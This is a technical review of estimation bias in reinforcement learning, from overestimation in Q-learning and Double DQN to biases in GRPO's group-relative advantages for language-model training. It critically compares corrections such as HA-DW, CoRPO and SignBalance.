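$$Q\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right),$$

where the inner $Q$ chooses an action and the outer $Q$ values it. Both use the same estimates, which is the source of the maximization bias proved earlier.

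The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015 replaces the table of estimates with a neural network that takes the last four screen frames and outputs a value for every action. It stores its latest million steps of play and trains on random samples of them. It computes its targets with a copy of the network, called the target network, that stays fixed for 10,000 steps at a time. Without the copy, every update to the estimates would also change the targets.

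### Overestimation without random rewards

The Atari games in DQN's tests were deterministic, so one might expect little overestimation. However, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that errors from any source can push the maximum up. Suppose $m$ actions all have the same true value $V$, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have an average square of $C > 0$. Then

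$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

If the errors in an agent's value estimates sum to zero but aren't all zero, the agent overestimates at least one action. With ten actions and a typical error of 1, the highest estimate is always at least 0.33 too high. If the errors are instead independent and normally distributed, with the same typical size, the highest estimate is about 1.54 too high on average.

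One illustration of overestimation uses ten actions whose true values are identical in every situation. A curve was fitted for each action to exact values at a number of points, with a different pair of neighbouring points left out for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through all the points they were given but were further off in the gaps, which made the overestimation worse. A bigger network that fits its data perfectly may therefore still overestimate in situations that are rare in that data.

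### Predicted and realised returns in 49 games

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver trained DQN separately on 49 games, for 200 million frames each. At regular intervals during training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps, took its highest estimated action value in each situation it visited, and averaged these estimates. After training, they ran the best policy the agent had learned and averaged the discounted returns it obtained from each situation. If the estimates were unbiased, their average at the end of training would match this average return.

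DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. The comparison probably understates the problem for agents that had got worse since their best evaluation, because it sets predictions for the current policy against returns from a better one. Small errors could build up considerably. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a maximum that is persistently too high by $c$ inflates value estimates by $99c$. At that discount factor, no policy can have a value above 100, because DQN's training limits each reward to between −1 and 1.

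In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's estimates of expected reward rose so high that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began. In Pong, DQN slightly overestimated its expected reward but still played about as well as possible.

The timing in Asterix and Wizard of Wor doesn't show whether overestimation caused the scores to fall or the reverse. When a policy deteriorates for some other reason, its returns fall at once but its estimates take time to follow, which also looks like growing overestimation. A better test is to change how the agent computes its targets and see whether the scores recover.

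### Choosing with one network and valuing with another

Double DQN makes this change. The current network, with parameters $\theta$, chooses the next action, and the target network, with older parameters $\theta^-$, values it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\right).$$

Double DQN is based on the double estimator, which uses one half of the data to choose an action and the other half to estimate its value. Its value estimates were much closer to its realised returns than DQN's were, and its learning in Asterix and Wizard of Wor was much more stable. The table gives scores over the 49 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

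| Test | DQN, median | Double DQN, median | DQN, mean | Double DQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, after a few idle steps | 93.5% | 114.7% | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| 30 minutes, from positions in a human's game | 47.5% | 88.4% | 122.0% | 273.1% |

Double DQN used settings tuned for DQN, so the comparison, if anything, favored DQN. However, the DQN scores came from earlier papers, and the gain was uneven. In the five-minute test, Double DQN scored higher in 30 games and lower in 18, and both agents scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN scored about 15,000 in Asterix, compared with about 6,000 for DQN, but only half as much as DQN in Centipede. Overall, this is good evidence that overestimation was hurting DQN, but it doesn't show that reducing overestimation helps in every game.

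Double DQN also removes only part of the bias. Its target network is an old copy of the current one, so the two probably overrate the same actions. If all actions are equally good and the two networks' errors are normal with the same standard deviation and correlation $\rho$, then choosing an action with one network and estimating its value with the other leaves a fraction $\rho$ of the original bias. With ten actions, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, this reduces the bias from 1.54 to 1.39.

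The correlation is highest just after each copy, when the networks are identical and Double DQN is the same as DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore tried copying a third as often. They also reduced random exploration and made a small change to the network. Together, these changes raised the median score in the 30-minute test from 88.4% to 116.7%.

### Two separately trained value functions

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, went back to the original idea and trained two value functions, each with its own target copy. The target for the first is

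$$r + \gamma\, Q\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_1^-);\, \theta_2^-\right),$$

and the second has the same target with the roles swapped. The two train on different random samples of past play, and the agent acts on the average of their estimates. In the main version they share all hidden layers of one network and have separate output layers.

The experiment used 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. A quarter of the time, the games repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, so outcomes were partly random. Overestimation was measured as the average value the agent predicted during evaluation games minus the average discounted return it went on to earn. Both numbers came from the same policy, unlike in the 2016 comparison.

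Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Deep Double Q-learning usually overestimated too, but by less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. Its average score over the whole of training was higher than Double DQN's in 47 games, and its aggregate score was 31% higher. The aggregate is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few huge scores don't dominate. The size of the overestimation is hard to average this way because games differ in the scale of their returns.

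Two further versions show what happens as the value functions share less.

| What the two value functions share | Estimates | Aggregate score against Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers | Usually too high | 31% higher |
| Only the layers that process the image | Lower, often too low | 32% higher |
| Nothing | Lowest, often too low | 23% higher |

The averages combine very different results from individual games. In Demon Attack, fully separate networks scored about 99,000 at the end of training, compared with 10,000 with shared layers and 9,000 for Double DQN. In Venture, separate networks scored 0, compared with 1,160 with shared layers and 629 for Double DQN. On a smaller set of 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each value function its own store of past play. This reduced overestimation again, but scores fell slightly with shared layers and substantially with separate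 networks.

The 31% gain can't be attributed entirely to lower overestimation. The new agent also updates its parameters half as often as Double DQN and keeps each target copy for twice as many steps of play, and training two outputs may help the shared layers learn more useful features. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled their agent's updates, it still overestimated less than Double DQN but scored worse. Halving Double DQN's updates did not improve its scores. They conclude that reducing overestimation doesn't necessarily improve play.

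### Taking the smaller of two estimates

An agent that controls a simulated robot can choose any force within a range at each joint, so it can't list its actions and take the one with the highest value. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to output an action that the value network, or critic, assigns a high value. The actor will tend to find actions whose values the critic overestimates, so the bias remains even though the agent doesn't compute an explicit maximum over actions.

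TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in 2018, trains two critics and takes the smaller of their estimates. If the actor's choice in situation $s'$ is $a'$, the target is

$$r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\right).$$

Soft Actor-Critic, another popular method for continuous control, does the same. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that this is quite different from Double Q-learning, because both critics estimate the value of the same action and are trained on the same samples towards the same target.

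Taking the minimum can make the estimates too low. Suppose both critics are right on average about a given action, and their errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. The smaller estimate is then too low on average by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}},$$

or $0.56\sigma$ for independent critics and $0.18\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.9. Whether the target ends up too high or too low depends on whether the actor's preference for overrated actions adds more than the minimum takes away. As Xue, Kudenko and Khosla (2026) note in *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning*, the minimum suppresses overestimation effectively but tends to underestimate, because nothing limits how low it can go.

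Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, turn the number of estimates into a control for the bias, in tasks where the agent can list its actions. Their agent keeps $N$ estimates of each action's value, takes the smallest for each action, and then takes the largest of these:

$$\max_{a'} \min_{i} Q_i(s',a').$$

If there are $M$ equally good actions and the errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the target's bias is

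$$\gamma\tau\left[1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k+1/N}\right].$$

With $N=1$ this reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's result for ordinary Q-learning. For eight actions the values are as follows.

| Number of estimates | Bias, as a multiple of $\gamma\tau$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.78 |
| 2 | +0.40 |
| 3 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.44 |

Four estimates nearly cancel the bias here, but with only two actions, two estimates are enough to make it slightly negative. The right number also depends on how much the actions differ, which the agent doesn't know. If a fixed amount of data is split among the estimates, each one is noisier, and $\tau$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$.

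The setting can also be adjusted during training. Waltz and Okhrin's estimator averages the value estimates of all actions that a statistical test doesn't distinguish from the action with the highest estimate. They interrupt training to run the agent's current best policy, compare its returns with the agent's estimates, and make the test stricter or laxer to reduce the difference. This requires additional play, but the experimenter doesn't have to search for the best setting in each task.

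Among the recent results, Nagarajan and colleagues' three versions amount to a way of tuning between over- and underestimation by varying how much two value functions share, and the best scores came with partial or full sharing. They caution that their method doesn't transfer straightforwardly to TD3 or Soft Actor-Critic. Xue and colleagues instead drop both the maximum and the minimum. Their agent learns a value $V(s)$ for each situation alongside its action values, and updates both towards

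$$r + \gamma V(s').$$

$V(s')$ reflects the actions that the agent took, so it doesn't single out an overrated action. Those actions include exploratory ones and, through stored experience, ones chosen by older policies, so $V(s')$ may be lower than the value of the agent's best current choice. On ten Atari games, an agent using this approach did as well as or better than seven others, including a version of Double DQN that takes the smaller of two estimates. These tests don't show how the approach would do with simulated robots, where TD3's use of the smaller estimate is most common.

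### Whether overestimation does harm

An agent that overrates every action by the same amount still ranks them correctly. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) reports an extreme case of overestimation in CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the best possible value is about 181. DQN's estimates were too high by 1,459 on average, about eight times the true value, yet it balanced the pole about as well as Double DQN, which underestimated. Reducing the discount factor to 0.97 cut the error to about 3.5, against a true value of about 34, and performance stayed the same. The study is small and its results are preliminary, but they suggest that even a large overestimate need not harm performance.

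Harm is more likely when the error varies between actions. Lan and colleagues tested this with a task in which overestimation can lead the agent to the better or the worse choice. The agent starts in situation A. If it goes right, the run ends with a reward of 0. If it goes left, it arrives in B and chooses among eight actions, each of which gives a reward of $\mu$ plus random noise between −1 and 1. Overestimation makes B look better than it is, so the agent is more likely to go left.

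When $\mu$ was positive and left was the better choice, ordinary Q-learning learned the best policy fastest. The Maxmin agents also made progress towards it, while Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When $\mu$ was negative, every method found the best policy, with Double Q-learning first and the Maxmin agents with the most estimates next. These results are averages over 5,000 runs. The paper's text gives $\mu$ as +1 or −1, but a figure caption gives +0.1 or −0.1, which is more plausible because at +1 no reward in B could be lower than the 0 on the right, and the choice would be too easy.

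Lan and colleagues attribute Double Q-learning's failure to underestimation. The double estimator is unbiased when all options are equally good, as the eight actions in B are, so something else about the agent must contribute. Adaptive sampling may be one cause, because an agent whose first few visits to B go badly seldom returns to correct its estimate. Overestimation offsets this by making the agent go back.

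Overestimation is an unreliable substitute for deliberate exploration. The bonus in upper-confidence-bound methods shrinks as the agent gathers evidence, but overestimation comes from the updates themselves, so the agent can be overoptimistic about actions it has tried many times. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this overoptimism "in the face of apparent certainty".

Underestimation can also reduce the reward an agent earns. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's blackjack experiment, Double Q-learning underestimated expected reward and earned less than ordinary Q-learning with a low, fixed step size. They explain that it played too defensively, keeping its hand when it should have drawn another card.

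Lan and colleagues tested their Maxmin agent in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and the agent loses an average of 1 point per step. As they made the reward noisier, the Maxmin agent stayed much more stable than ordinary or Double Q-learning. When the reward's standard deviation was 50, ordinary Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. It isn't clear that lower bias was the reason for Maxmin's advantage, because taking a minimum over several estimates also changes the variance. In seven other games, the neural-network version of the Maxmin agent matched or beat the other methods. But Lan and colleagues used the number of estimates that performed best in each game, and picking the best of eight noisy results probably overstates the method's performance a little.

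### Noise, network error and changing targets

All these experiments measure the predicted value minus the realised return, and at least three kinds of error contribute to this difference. Random rewards and a limited number of tries produce sampling noise. A network can't fit every value exactly and must extrapolate to situations it hasn't been trained on. The training targets also keep changing, because they depend on the agent's own estimates and its changing policy.

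A few of the tests rule out one of the three causes of error. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's gridworld, the agent stores its values in a table, so there is no network error. Each step gives a reward of −12 or 10 at random and reaching the goal gives 5, which makes the true value of the starting position 0.36. Q-learning estimated it at 14.75 and Double Q-learning at −7.58. When Wagenbach and Sabatelli averaged past rewards before using them in Q-learning's updates, the error became small, which suggests that noisy rewards were mainly responsible. A low, fixed learning rate also reduced the error. CartPole's rewards aren't random, so DQN's much larger error there must come mostly from its network and its changing targets, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

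Sampling noise is also larger when successive observations are correlated, as the frames of a game are. Waltz and Okhrin show that correlated observations act like a smaller independent sample. They consider two equal options with 100 observations each and a standard deviation of 10. If successive observations have a correlation of 0.75, the 100 observations are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the bias of the larger average rises from 0.56 to about 1.5. Correlation between the two options, which also occurs in an agent's experience, reduces this bias because shared errors don't change which option looks better.

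Changes to the agent tend to affect several sources of error at once. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each of the two value functions its own store of past play, the functions became less correlated, but each had half as much data to learn from. Fully separate networks have more independent errors but can't learn from each other's training. These tests therefore don't show which error shrank when overestimation fell, or whether underestimation caused a lower score.

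Experimenters record the predicted value of the action the agent picks, which is usually the one with the highest estimate. Because of the optimizer's curse, they would measure some overestimation even if the training targets were perfect. To separate this effect from errors that build up during training, an experimenter could freeze the policy and compare predictions with fresh returns, both for actions chosen at random and for those the agent prefers.

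## Experiments in language-model training with small groups of answers

Garg, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CoRPO* (2025) that a value network for a language model is often about as large as the model itself and hard to train accurately. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead estimates the model's expected reward on each question from a small group of answers, typically 4 to 16. It discards the estimate after one batch, so errors can't build up through stored values as they do in Q-learning, but they can still change how much each answer and question counts in training.

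### The group's mean as a baseline

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and let the reward $r_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th of $G$ answers is correct and 0 otherwise. The true advantage of that answer is $r_i - p$. Because $p$ is unknown, plain GRPO subtracts the group's average reward $\hat p$ instead, so its estimate is $\hat A_i = r_i - \hat p$.

The average $\hat p$ includes the answer's own reward. Given $r_i$, the other $G-1$ rewards each have an expected value of $p$, so the estimated advantage is on average

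$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i \mid r_i] = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)p}{G} = \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)(r_i - p).$$

With eight answers, each advantage is on average 7/8 of its true size. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the same factor and note that a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each answer in a group of $G$ with the average of the other $G-1$, removes it. The resulting advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times the plain one in every group, not only on average. With eight answers, switching to the leave-one-out baseline is therefore the same as making the training steps one seventh larger, and common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the steps anyway.

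The shrinkage carries over to the training update, because policy gradient methods multiply each answer's effect on the parameters by its advantage. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward doesn't alter the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1. The average update from a group is therefore

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\nabla p,$$

where $\nabla p$ is the gradient, the direction in which $p$ rises fastest. The factor is the same for easy and hard questions, so it can't favour either.

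### Groups with mixed results

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, because groups whose answers are all right or all wrong have no effect on the model.

Suppose a model with a 10% success rate writes 1,000 groups of eight answers. About 570 groups are mixed, and practically all of the 800 or so correct answers are in them. The mixed groups contain about 4,556 answers, so their average success rate is 800/4,556, or 17.6%. In general, the average baseline in mixed groups is

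$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}.$$

This average is above $p$ when $p$ is less than one half, equal to $p$ at one half, and below $p$ when $p$ is greater than one half. Since the error in an advantage is $p - \hat p$, this implies Yang and colleagues' main theorem, that advantages in mixed groups are too low on average for hard questions and too high for easy ones. They define a hard question as one that the model gets right less than half the time.

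The theorem averages over all answers in a group. Yang and colleagues also give separate formulas for correct and wrong answers. For groups of eight, these formulas produce the following figures, with the true advantages in brackets.

| Success rate | Share of groups that are mixed | Average baseline in mixed groups | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 12.9% | 0.87 (0.99) | −0.13 (−0.01) |
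| 10% | 57% | 17.6% | 0.79 (0.90) | −0.17 (−0.10) |
| 30% | 94% | 31.8% | 0.61 (0.70) | −0.29 (−0.30) |
| 50% | 99% | 50.0% | 0.44 (0.50) | −0.44 (−0.50) |
| 90% | 57% | 82.4% | 0.17 (0.10) | −0.79 (−0.90) |

At a 10% success rate, a correct answer receives 0.79 instead of 0.90, the same 7/8 shrinkage that applies to every answer when all groups count. Counting only mixed groups has almost no further effect on correct answers, because a group that contains a correct answer to a hard question is almost certain to be mixed. But it increases the penalty for wrong answers from 0.10 to 0.17. On easy questions the pattern reverses, and correct answers receive too much.

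For very hard questions, the baseline is too high in every mixed group. A mixed group of eight has an average of at least 1/8, so it overestimates any success rate below 12.5%. The average error falls quickly as groups grow. At a 10% success rate, it is 7.6 percentage points with eight answers, 2.3 with 16 and 0.4 with 32.

### Whether the model learns too little from hard questions

Yang and colleagues argue that this bias can make a model learn too little from hard questions and over-exploit easy ones. They claim the bias only for mixed groups and state that the baseline's average error over all groups is zero. So whether the bias affects learning depends on what happens to the other groups.

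Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute zero to the average update if they stay in the batch. At a 10% success rate, the average update from a mixed group is 1.54 times the true gradient, but only 57% of groups are mixed, so the average over all groups is 0.57 × 1.54, or about 7/8 of the true gradient again. Hard questions therefore get the same relative weight as they would if the model's success rate were known. The setup table in Yang and colleagues' paper lists filtering as off for every method, so their experiments apparently kept these groups.

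A developer may instead discard uniform groups to avoid wasting computation. If the model then retries the same question until it produces a mixed group, the question's average update is the usual one divided by the chance of a mixed group. This gives more weight to very hard and very easy questions, the opposite of under-learning. With groups of eight, a question with a 1% success rate would count nearly 13 times as much, relative to its true gradient, as one with a 50% success rate. The model would also need about 13 attempts, or 104 answers, to produce one mixed group for the harder question.

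If the developer fills the gap in the batch with another randomly chosen question, the distortion cancels. For example, a question with a 10% success rate enters the batch only 57% of the time, but counts 1/0.57 times as much when it does.

Models learn slowly from hard questions, and would do so even with exact advantages. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the credit for correct answers averages $p(1-p)$ over all its answers, which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.09 at 10%. Developers who want faster progress on hard questions can give them more weight, but this changes the training objective rather than correcting an estimate of it.

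### Eight answers against 128

To test for the bias, Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with four billion parameters, answer questions from two mathematics datasets, MATH and DAPO-Math-17k. From each dataset they picked 50 questions that the model had answered correctly exactly once in eight attempts and 50 that it had answered incorrectly exactly once in eight. They then sampled 128 answers to each question to estimate the model's accuracy more precisely. If the eight attempts had made a question with one correct answer look too easy, fewer than 16 of the 128 answers should be correct.

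| Selected questions | MATH | DAPO-Math-17k |
|---|---|---|
| One correct in 8, fewer than 16 correct in 128 | 24 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| One wrong in 8, fewer than 16 wrong in 128 | 12 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

Yang and colleagues cite these counts as evidence that small groups give rare answers too little weight, but most questions in each of the four sets did not show that error. For 26 of the 50 MATH questions with one correct answer in eight, the success rate in the larger sample was at least 1/8, so the lone correct answer received about the right credit or too much.

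This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes a question and averages over the groups of answers it might produce. In the experiment, the group's result is fixed and the questions that produced it vary, so the outcome depends on the mix of questions in the dataset. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 31% of questions with one correct answer in eight would have a true success rate below 1/8, but in a dataset of very hard questions, nearly all such questions would.

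### Reweighting by difficulty

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy over recent batches and treats a question as hard if the group's average is below $C$. It then multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\, e^{\pm|\hat p - C|},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. The sign is positive for correct answers to hard questions and for wrong answers to easy ones, and negative otherwise.

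The weights are considerably larger than needed to correct the bias. Suppose the model's running accuracy is 50% and one answer in a group of eight is correct. With $\lambda = 1.3$, HA-DW multiplies the correct answer's advantage by 1.89 and each wrong answer's by 0.89. Undoing the shrinkage would require multiplying every answer's advantage by 8/7, or about 1.14, for every question. The paper proves that a suitable $\lambda$ brings the advantage closer to its true value, but the suitable range varies with the question, and training uses a single $\lambda$ for all questions.

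In the main experiments, three models were trained on the 7,500 MATH questions with groups of eight answers. The table gives their average scores on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Model | Maths, GRPO | Maths, with HA-DW | Code, GRPO | Code, with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 72.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 48.4 |

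The gains are probably real. Over five independent runs with the smaller Qwen model, the average improvement on each mathematics benchmark was between 1.4 and 3.2 points, several times the variation between runs. HA-DW led to somewhat longer answers, but it still scored 48.0 against 46.5 when both methods could generate only 120 million tokens in total. On MATH-500, it improved the score by 3.4 points on the hardest questions and made little difference on the rest. However, Yang and colleagues compared seven values of $\lambda$ on the same benchmarks, and the main result uses the best one. With $\lambda = 1$, the average was 47.4.

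HA-DW's gains may not come from correcting the bias. Doubling the group to 16 answers removes about 70% of the conditional error at a 10% success rate and also makes the baseline less noisy. Yet it raised plain GRPO's average only from 46.5 to 47.0, while HA-DW with eight answers reached 48.7. If the bias were what limited GRPO's performance, the larger groups should have helped more. More likely, extra weight on rare successes is useful in its own right, at least for these models and benchmarks.

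The history component seems to matter little. Replacing the running accuracy with a fixed threshold of 40%, 50% or 60% gave averages of 48.1, 47.8 and 48.0. The quality of the rewards matters more. When Yang and colleagues reversed the rewards on a random subset of hard questions, HA-DW's lead over GRPO fell from 2.2 points to 0.6. A method that amplifies rare successes also amplifies wrong answers that the checker has marked as correct.

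### Graded rewards and failed answers

Garg and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which answers receive too much credit. They note that a group's average reward matches the expected reward on average, but is too low in about half of all groups if its errors are roughly normally distributed. Every advantage in those groups is then too high, and training may settle too early on mediocre answers.

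If rewards are only right or wrong and all eight answers to a hard question fail, the group's average is below the expected reward, but every advantage is 0, so training doesn't reinforce any of the wrong answers. With graded rewards, it can. Suppose a judge scores answers from −2 to 2, with negative scores for wrong ones, and four answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average is −1.75, so the last answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and training makes it more likely, although it is wrong.

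The estimate of +0.75 may be quite accurate, because the answer did score better than the model usually does. The objection is to the reward scale, which gives partial credit for failure. An accurate baseline would also produce a positive advantage whenever the model's expected reward was below −1.

Garg and colleagues' method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), keeps the baseline at or above a minimum score for a correct answer. If that minimum is 0, the four answers above get advantages of −2, −2, −2 and −1, so all of them become less likely. Once the group's average exceeds the minimum, the method is the same as GRPO. CoRPO is designed never to reinforce a failed answer, even though this makes the advantages too low for poor groups.

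The CoRPO paper describes training Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of solutions and reports that CoRPO generalized better than GRPO from code to mathematics and from mathematics to code. HA-DW raises the credit for rare successes, while CoRPO lowers the credit of every answer in a poor group, and both papers report improvements over GRPO. The results are compatible because the reward types and tasks differ, but they make it hard to infer the direction of GRPO's bias from the success of a correction.

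### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If $n^+$ answers are correct and $n^-$ are wrong, a correct answer then gets

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^-}{n^+}}$$

and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$. One correct answer among eight earns 2.65, and in an evenly split group each correct answer earns 1.

This changes the relative weight of questions even if uniform groups stay in the batch. For right-or-wrong rewards, the average update still points along the true gradient, but its length is multiplied by

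$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\right]}{p(1-p)}.$$

In very large groups $\hat p$ is close to $p$, and the factor becomes $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. In small groups the growth stops, because when $p$ is near 0 or 1 the answers in most groups are all wrong or all correct, and those groups contribute nothing. The table shows the weight of a question relative to one with a 50% success rate. Questions with a 90% success rate have the same weight as those with 10%, and 99% the same as 1%.

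| Success rate | Plain advantage, all groups kept | Plain advantage, groups of 8, retried until mixed | Divided by standard deviation, groups of 8 | Divided by standard deviation, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.74 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 1% | 1 | 12.8 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

The original GRPO gives hard questions more weight than their effect on the average success rate would justify. Yang and colleagues show that dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't remove the bias they describe. At a 10% success rate, their formula gives a correct answer an average advantage of 2.09 after this division, compared with 3 if the true mean and standard deviation were known. Using the true values would weight the question 1.67 times as heavily as one with a 50% success rate, so 3 isn't a neutral standard.

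### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

Division does more damage when the reward depends on chance. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict the probability of an event, such as whether an experiment will succeed. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the prediction equals the true probability, so a model that maximizes it should be well calibrated, meaning events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

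Division prevents this. For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the predictions in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. One outcome determines all the rewards in the group.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, plain | Advantage of 0.9, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
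| Average | | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.4 |

The prediction of 0.9 has a small positive advantage when the event happens and a large negative one when it doesn't, so its average advantage is negative before dividing by the standard deviation. But within each group, the standard deviation equals the size of the gain or loss, so dividing by it turns a gain into +1 and a loss into −1. The more extreme prediction then receives +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, which makes its average advantage positive. Training therefore makes that prediction more likely, and the same logic applies to any still more extreme prediction.

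In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used a minimal model that chooses one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it on 10,000 questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own random success rate. After training with standard GRPO, the model predicted 0.01 for every category with a true success rate below one half and 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half.

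The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B on results from a genetic study. The model had to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. It wrote four predictions per question, and the researchers tested it on genes it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method that GRPO simplifies, trains a value network.

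| Method | Simulated data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four methods predicted the more likely outcome about equally well, with accuracies of 75% on the simulated data and 67% or 68% on the gene data, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The simulated results barely changed when training used several updates per batch and limited how far each could change the model's probabilities, so the division seems to be responsible. Bereket and Leskovec's explanation is an approximation for large groups, but the effect also appeared in the second experiment, which used groups of only four.

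The comparison doesn't imply that dividing by the group's standard deviation is harmful in mathematics, where every question has one correct answer and the group's rewards don't share a random outcome. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, averaged 34.23 on eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.24 for GRPO. With a larger model, the averages were 42.51 and 42.80. A leave-one-out baseline scored 34.75 with the first model and 43.05 with the larger one, although its advantages differ from the undivided ones only by a constant factor of 16/15. If everything else in the training was the same, as the paper states, chance alone can produce differences of about half a point.

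### Credit for lucky guesses

Wang and colleagues object to the division because it can give a very large advantage to an answer that was right by luck. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, that answer gets $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87, whether the model reasoned its way to it or guessed. They call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing "spurious", and write the success rate as

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g,$$

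where $p_r$ is the chance that the model reasons correctly and $p_g$ is the chance that it hits the right answer otherwise. On a question with four options, $p_g$ is about 1/4, so 16 guesses produce four correct answers on average.

Guessing can also work on questions that aren't multiple choice. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 MATH questions by the form of their answers and found that 56% had short answers that could plausibly be guessed. For about a quarter of all the questions, the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, and a random guess in that range is right 4.8% of the time. In a group of 16 such guesses, exactly one is right 37% of the time, and that guess would get the advantage of 3.87.

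Across the whole dataset, always answering "2", the most common answer, would be right for 2.69% of the questions, and no guesser who ignores the question can do better. Wang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 20.6% for guessing at random among the ten most common answers, but this must be the share of questions whose answer is one of those ten. A random pick among them would be right about 2% of the time.

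Guessing can have a negative average advantage even when one lucky guess gets a large positive one, because unlucky guesses get negative advantages. Suppose half the answers to a four-option question come from reasoning that succeeds 80% of the time, and the other half are random guesses. The overall success rate is 52.5%. With 16 answers and an advantage equal to the reward minus the group mean, reasoned answers average +0.26 and guesses −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these averages but not their signs. Lucky guesses mainly make updates noisier, especially when successful reasoning is rare. If a developer wants the model to reason even where a guess would get as much reward, the reward is misspecified, and estimating it better won't help.

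Wang and colleagues' alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer an advantage of $-n^+/n^-$, so the advantages in a group sum to zero. The table compares it with the other two forms for groups of 16. Each cell gives the advantage of a correct answer, then that of a wrong one.

| Correct answers in the group | Plain | Divided by standard deviation | SignBalance |
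|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94, −0.06 | 3.87, −0.26 | 1, −0.07 |
| 8 | 0.50, −0.50 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 15 | 0.06, −0.94 | 0.26, −3.87 | 1, −15 |

Wang and colleagues say that the size of an advantage no longer depends on how many answers in the group were right, but this is true only for correct answers. The size of a wrong answer's advantage depends on that number more strongly than before, and the only wrong answer to an easy question gets an advantage of −15.

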